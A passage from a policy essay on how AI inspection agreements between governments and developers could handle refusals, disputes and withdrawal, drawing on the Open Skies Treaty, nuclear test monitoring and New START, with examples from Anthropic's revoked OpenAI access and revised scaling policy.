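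Sheehan doesn't expect officials to believe each other's promises. But specialists who talk for several days can usually tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger or is repeating prepared statements. Without such contact, leaders in each country tend to assume that the other has abandoned safety to develop AI faster.

This is a sensible place to start because neither side has to open a data centre or sign anything, but it provides much weaker evidence than an inspection. The Chinese and American experts who take part could be excellent and still have no influence over what a company or an army does with its newest model. Sheehan accepts that a knowledgeable delegation doesn't guarantee action, and that his approach may not be enough.

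Sheehan and IFP disagree somewhat about what the official dialogue is for. IFP recommends that the United States use it to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and warns against bargaining, such as a Chinese offer to do more on safety in return for American chips. The two aims are compatible if the preparation stays technical. Experts could compare monitoring devices for a year without either government promising to install one, and their findings would be ready to use if relations improved.

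### Doubts about the nuclear comparison

Panda and McKeon complain that AI researchers often mix up two kinds of nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks civilian nuclear programmes within states to make sure nobody diverts material to weapons. Arms control inspectors check whether states that already have weapons are keeping an agreement with each other. Civilian inspection is a better model for watching how companies use their data centres, while arms control inspection is a better model for an agreement between the United States and China. Daley's reference case needs elements of both, because governments would make the agreement but companies would own most of the chips.

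They also write that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. For example, scientists had known for years how to measure explosions before the 1988 experiments, which took place because relations between the two governments had improved. On this view, better chip monitors would make an AI agreement possible but not much more likely.

Nuclear test monitoring also has technical limits as a model for AI verification. A nuclear test produces a signal that any country with good seismometers can record, and few industrial events resemble it. A forbidden training run is harder to distinguish because it uses the same chips and electricity as thousands of permitted jobs. The physics of explosions also stayed the same during the twenty years seismologists spent on their network, while AI monitors will face new chips and training methods every year.

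Daley uses the comparison only for methods. Some of the nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was about as strong as the other and could not escape retaliation. By 1988 both countries had had nuclear weapons for almost 40 years, and neither expected a few more tests to give it lasting dominance. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying of the competition with China that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believes that has little reason to warn a rival about a training run that might decide the competition.

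## Refusals, disputes and withdrawal

Open Skies members restricted one another's flights for a decade before any of them left the treaty. The table shows the main disputes, most of which Davis describes.

| Began | Restriction | Stated reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Russia closes a ten-kilometre strip along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia | It regards both regions as independent states outside the treaty | Russia eased the rule in 2018 and restored it in 2019 |
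| 2012 | Georgia refuses all Russian flights | Its territorial integrity | No agreement by the end of 2020 |
| 2014 | Russia limits flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km | Air safety | Russia allowed one flight of 505 km in February 2020 |
| February 2016 | Turkey rejects a Russian route near Syria | The two sides had not agreed on a route | The flight never took place |
| September 2017 | The United States shortens Russian flights over Hawaii and ends overnight stays at two air bases | Russia's own restrictions | Russia ended overnight stays at three airfields |
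| September 2019 | Russia refuses part of an American and Canadian flight over a military exercise | Air safety | The United States rejected another time slot |

Kaliningrad is a heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, cut off from the rest of the country. In April 2014 a Polish crew flew about 1,500 kilometres back and forth over it, and Moscow complained that the flight had disrupted the region's only international airport. The US State Department, quoted by the European Leadership Network (2020), found that Russia had no right to set a flight distance limit for one region that was shorter than the treaty's limit for the airfield. Russia replied that foreign crews could still photograph 77% to 98% of Kaliningrad, while its own crews could photograph only 2.7% of Alaska (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*).

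The comparison with Alaska is weak, because Alaska is more than 100 times the size of Kaliningrad and no single flight could cover much of it. The 77% figure for Kaliningrad also looks too high. A panoramic camera that covers a strip 17 kilometres wide photographs at most 8,500 square kilometres in a 500-kilometre flight, or about 56% of the region. To reach 77% with the same camera, the crew would have to fly at about 11 kilometres, where the pictures are less sharp and cloud is more likely to spoil them. The Polish flight was long enough to cover the whole region.

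Both sides could cite the treaty in the dispute over flights near Georgia. It bars aircraft from flying within ten kilometres of the border of any non-member. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent, so it treated them as non-members. Nearly all other countries consider them part of Georgia, which is a member.

Turkey's refusal is harder to defend. A Russian crew had already reached Turkey when its hosts rejected a route that included areas along the Syrian border, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on Turkey's violation* (2016). Turkey had shot down a Russian bomber near that border ten weeks earlier. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Spokesman of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Turkey* (2016) says that the two sides could not agree on a route and that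 Russia's limits on flights over its own territory were well known. But a host may not change a route to keep a place from being observed, and the Turkish statement gives no safety reason for the refusal.

In September 2019, Russia said the air traffic around its Tsentr exercise made the American and Canadian flight unsafe. That may have been true, but one of the main purposes of the flights was to check that military exercises were not preparations for real military action. A later flight would have been of little use if the troops had already left.

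### Why the commission could not settle the disputes

The Open Skies Consultative Commission can act only if no member objects, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article XIII* explains. A state accused of a breach and its accuser can therefore each block a finding they oppose. The treaty provides no court or arbitrator to break a deadlock.

Members could still settle disputes that required only a minor concession. In 2016, for example, Russia dropped an altitude restriction over Chechnya. The dispute over Georgia's border was harder to settle. The United States would not accept the closed strip because that would have implied that South Ossetia was a country.

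Sokov (2021), in *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty*, argues that most of the disputes were solvable. Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, reports that in 2018 Russia allowed flights along the disputed border and did not ask to fly over Georgia, but restored the restriction a year later because Georgia had not changed its position. He blames Washington for insisting that Russia admit its violations and correct them on American terms, while treating Russia's complaints as baseless. The criticism seems partly fair, since even the State Department conceded that some of the complaints were matters of interpretation. But Russia kept the Kaliningrad limit for almost six years, then relaxed it by five kilometres when Washington was already close to leaving the treaty.

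Without a ruling, members responded to restrictions by imposing their own. The American delegation announced a new 900-kilometre limit on Russian surveillance flights over Hawaii in Vienna on 26 September 2017, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The Pentagon hoped this would "change Russia's calculus" (Dayton Daily News, *Hawaii part of U.S. restrictions on Russian surveillance flights*). Russia's limits on American flights took effect on 1 January 2018, according to RFE/RL's *Russia To Limit U.S. Military Surveillance Flights Over Russia Next Year* (2017).

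The Deep Cuts Commission's *How to fix, preserve and strengthen the Open Skies Treaty* calls the American measures reversible, which is sensible in a countermeasure. But they were poorly targeted. Russia had flown over Hawaii only twice in 2016 and 2017, so a shorter route there barely affected it. The limit on Hawaii also did nothing for Poland and Lithuania, which had the most reason to watch Kaliningrad.

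### How the United States and Russia left

Article XV of the treaty lets a member leave without giving a reason. The member must give at least six months' notice to the other members and to Canada or Hungary, which keep the treaty's documents. Canada and Hungary must then convene a conference between 30 and 60 days after the notice to discuss the effects of the departure, but the conference cannot prevent it.

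US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would withdraw from the Open Skies Treaty, and said notice would follow the next day. He cited the Russian restrictions and accused Moscow of using photographs from its treaty flights to choose targets for missiles. He also said Washington might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. All 34 members met online on 6 July, and the United States left on 22 November.

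A law passed in 2019 required the administration to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. According to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), the administration argued that Congress could not restrict the president in this way and ignored the law. If it had warned Congress on 21 May, it could not have given notice until 18 September or left until mid-March 2021, two months into the next presidential term. Sokov doubts that President Donald Trump chose the date in order to leave before that term began, since he expected to win the election, but thinks some officials may have wanted to make the exit irreversible.

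The United States did not rejoin the Open Skies Treaty under Joe Biden, although he had condemned the withdrawal as a candidate. Rejoining would have required the votes of two thirds of the Senate or a disputed legal shortcut. In March 2021 his administration told allies that rejoining a treaty Russia was still violating would send the "wrong message", as Graef recounts. It told Russia on 27 May that it would not return. By then the Air Force had begun to send its two Open Skies aircraft to a storage site in Arizona.

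Russia had already asked the remaining members to promise not to pass its data to Washington, and had started its own withdrawal when they refused, but it offered to change course if the United States rejoined. After the United States declined, President Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia gave notice on 18 June. NATO asked it to reconsider, but Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told the members' conference in July that "the train has left" (Reif and Bugos, 2021, *Members Discuss Open Skies Treaty After Russia Withdraws*). Russia's membership ended on 18 December 2021.

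### Why they left

Russia's violations alone do not adequately explain why the United States left the Open Skies Treaty. Russia closed the strip near Georgia in 2010 and limited flights over Kaliningrad in 2014. Yet the State Department raised only compliance concerns in its public reports until 2018, when it declared Russia in violation in the first report written entirely under Trump. European governments shared many of the concerns but did not think they justified leaving. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that he and his French, Polish and British colleagues had told Pompeo so repeatedly.

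The administration also argued that the flights were obsolete. Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said anyone could download commercial satellite images in seconds. Critics replied the flights could not be both obsolete and a serious intelligence threat. The two claims are partly compatible, because a country with weaker satellites could gain more from the same photographs, although Russia could also buy commercial images.

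The flights had some value even for the United States. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that the flights had photographed long stretches of Russian railway that a satellite would have trouble capturing in one pass, and had previewed sites that inspectors would later visit under nuclear treaties. The United States also got less out of the treaty than it could have, because its old aircraft broke down so often that it completed only 64% of its planned flights over Russia in 2017.

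Domestic politics best explains the timing of the US withdrawal. From 2014, Congress repeatedly attached conditions to funding for flights and new equipment. Defense Secretary James Mattis told a senator in May 2018 that the treaty was still in the country's best interests, but he left the Pentagon at the end of that year, and the administration was already abandoning other arms agreements. Sokov sees the withdrawal as part of a longer decline, as successive presidents stopped putting political effort into arms control. Biden's decision not to rejoin gives that view some support, though the Senate would have made it hard for any president to return. The treaty's low value to the United States probably made it easier to leave, and the violations gave opponents an argument they could make publicly.

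Russia's decision to withdraw is easier to understand. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that access to American territory had been the key condition for ratifying the treaty. If Russia had stayed, America's allies could still have observed its territory, and perhaps shared what they saw with Washington, while Russia could no longer observe the United States. Two Russian experts nevertheless argued in 2020 that Russia should stay because it mostly used the treaty to watch Europe.

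### What the other members lost

When Russia left the Open Skies Treaty, the remaining 32 members lost the right to photograph the country most of them worried about. Canada had made more than half its flights over Russia and Belarus. Some governments still applied to fly over Russia in 2022, but Russia refused, and members ended 2021 without agreeing on how to distribute flights. *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty* (Rammer, 2021) quotes Graef as saying that without Russia the treaty "loses its rationale".

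They also lost equipment. By the end of 2021 only eight of them had certified aircraft with sensors, and one of those, Bulgaria, had stopped flying. Sweden, which had rented its aircraft to other members, decided to stop doing so in 2022. Belarus had relied on Russian aircraft and had none of its own.

When the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, it gave up a way to show support for other countries as well as a source of photographs. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Turbulence in arms control* cites the 2018 US flight in support of Ukraine after Russia seized Ukrainian ships. A government can't easily show support with a secret satellite.

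Russia invaded Ukraine about ten weeks after its membership in the Open Skies Treaty ended. Commercial satellites had photographed the troops gathering, so other governments could see the buildup without treaty flights. A few more flights are unlikely to have changed Moscow's plans, but they would have given smaller states images they had taken themselves.

The Open Skies treaty remains in force, and its commission still exists. The German Federal Foreign Office's arms control report for 2025 has a page on measures under the treaty. Members can practise flying together, keep their crews trained and photograph countries such as Ukraine and Bosnia and Herzegovina if those countries agree to host the flights. Some experts have proposed using the aircraft for environmental monitoring or disaster relief. Germany used its new Open Skies aircraft to photograph floods in July 2021, though this was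 outside the treaty. These uses are reasonable, but they do little to reassure rivals.

### New START

A state can stop inspections long before it formally leaves a treaty. From November 2020, two months before it announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, Russia made no flights under the treaty and imposed quarantine rules that in practice kept foreign crews out.

The same thing happened on a larger scale under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia refused inspections, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from reaching the United States. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The United States called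 the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing some of its data in response. The treaty expired in February 2026 (SIPRI, 2026).

New START still had some effect during those years because it limited weapons, and both governments said they would keep to the limits. Each could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and bombers, though not the warheads inside a missile. Open Skies did not limit weapons, so a member that refused every flight would have been complying with almost none of the treaty. An AI agreement that consisted only of mutual testing would be just as vulnerable to refusals.

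### Revoked access and dropped commitments

AI developers have so far had much less to withdraw from, but two decisions by Anthropic show how quickly access and promises can change.

On 1 August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, breaching terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, and the two companies still published their cross-evaluation later that month.

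Anthropic's exception for safety tests was sensible, but OpenAI had no right to it. Anthropic alone decided whether there had been a breach, what the penalty should be and which uses counted as safety work. An inspection agreement should give testers separate accounts that the host can't close over a commercial dispute. If the host suspects testers are misusing an account, it could limit that account while someone outside both companies examines the records.

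The other decision, made in February 2026, was to drop a commitment Anthropic had made alone. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause the training of more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and more careful ones would lose their ability to do research on the most advanced models. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to regular reports on risk.

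Anthropic's reasoning resembles Russia's in 2021, since neither wanted to remain bound when its main rival was not. A critic could fairly reply that a promise to pause gives little assurance if the company drops it once pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic could make the change without notifying a treaty partner or waiting for a conference to meet. A reciprocal agreement would remove Anthropic's stated objection by binding its rivals too, but the objection would return as soon as one important rival left.

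### What a departing developer keeps

After Russia left the Open Skies Treaty, it and the remaining members kept the photographs they had taken of each other's bases. Those photographs become less useful as armies move and build. A developer that withdraws from mutual inspections can keep material that does more lasting damage to the developers it inspected.

When a developer withdraws, its engineers may already have learned how a rival's model handles a difficult task, or which line of research failed. They can't unlearn this, and they may use it without realising. The developer may also secretly keep copies of the rival's transcripts or even weights.

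Tests can also leak to the developer being tested. If a rival sends 300 secret questions through a developer's API, the developer's servers receive all of them. The developer can then leave the agreement, train its next model on those questions and publish an excellent score. The remaining members would have to write new tests, which could take months of expert work in a subject such as biological weapons.

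A developer could also inspect its counterpart and then withdraw before being inspected itself. Suppose two companies agree to inspect each other four times a year. If one completes all four of its inspections before the other starts, it can withdraw four inspections ahead. Alternating limits the lead to one inspection, and the companies can reduce that advantage further by testing at the same time and withholding both sets of results until both are ready.

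### Notice and graduated responses

Six months' notice of withdrawal would be long by AI standards. At OpenAI's 2026 pace of about one main model every 44 days, it would cover four releases. The notice would mainly give rivals time to prepare. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days and a departing developer starts one only when its duties end, the others would have about nine months between the notice and the finished model, compared with about four months if only one month's notice were required.

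Both figures assume that the developer complies until its withdrawal takes effect. Russia's quarantine rules suggest it might not, so an agreement should include rules for the notice period. For example, it could require a final inspection of the developer's most capable internal model within 30 days. If the developer refused, its rivals could immediately stop admitting its inspectors.

Most disputes should end well before withdrawal. A member whose access was restricted could first ask for a written explanation, then take the case to a technical panel, which would have two weeks to answer. If the panel agreed that the host had broken the rules, the member could withhold the same kind of access in return. For instance, a developer that hid its models' reasoning would lose access to the reasoning of its rival's models but keep its other rights. The penalty would end when the original restriction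 did. This would avoid the mismatch that arose under the Open Skies Treaty, when the United States responded to Russian limits on flights over Kaliningrad by limiting flights over Hawaii.

The panel would need the power to decide without the accused party's consent. The OSCE's forerunner adopted such a rule, known as consensus minus one, in January 1992 and used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia. A small group of AI developers might exclude both the accuser and the accused from the vote. This wouldn't force a determined company to admit inspectors, and it probably wouldn't have settled the status of South Ossetia. But the panel could at least issue a finding for customers, investors and regulators to read, which the Open Skies commission could not do.

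### Duties that outlast membership

A member that leaves should still have to keep its rivals' secrets, store or destroy their records as agreed, and keep their test questions out of its training data. Companies could put these duties in a contract enforceable in court and pay a deposit that they would lose for a proven breach. If rivals expected to prove only one breach in four, the deposit would have to be more than four times what a company could gain by cheating. Governments have no comparable court, so they should share less information that would be dangerous for a former partner to have.

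### When one departure causes another

A single exit can also make others more likely. Suppose six developers join an agreement, and each will stay only if it has enough partners. One needs all five others, and the rest need four, three, two, one and none. If the developer that needs none leaves for its own reasons, the one that needs five has only four partners and leaves too. The one that needs four then has only three, and so on until nobody remains. But if the developer that needs five would accept four, no one else would leave after the first departure.

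An agreement can reduce the harm each departure does to the remaining members. Members could decide in advance that inspections of a former member automatically pass to those who remain. Open Skies members had to negotiate a new distribution by consensus after Russia gave notice, and they failed. Members could also promise to readmit quickly, on the old terms, any company that asked to rejoin within a year. In 2020, by contrast, Russia ruled out any special procedure to ease an American return to Open Skies.

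Open Skies lost most of its purpose when the two largest military powers left, even though the other 32 governments stayed. If an AI agreement depends on two or three leading developers, its terms should state this and let the remaining members suspend their most sensitive duties when one of those developers leaves, without ending the whole agreement. For example, they could close their unreleased models to inspectors but keep exchanging warnings about dangerous capabilities.

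### The case for an easy exit

All these rules could discourage companies from joining. A developer can't know how an agreement will work in three years, and the right to leave limits what it can lose. Suppose it sees a one in five chance that the agreement will cost it $10 million a month until it can leave. With six months' notice, the expected loss is $12 million. With a five-year commitment, it is $120 million. A developer that expects $50 million in benefits would join if it could leave with six months' notice, but not if it had to commit for five years.

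The objection is strong, and it probably applies to governments too. If negotiators made exit very difficult, fewer members might join, or the same members might accept only weaker inspections. But the objection has much less force against duties to protect what a member has already learned than against long commitments. A developer could be free to stop admitting inspectors after six months and still be barred from training on its rivals' secret tests.
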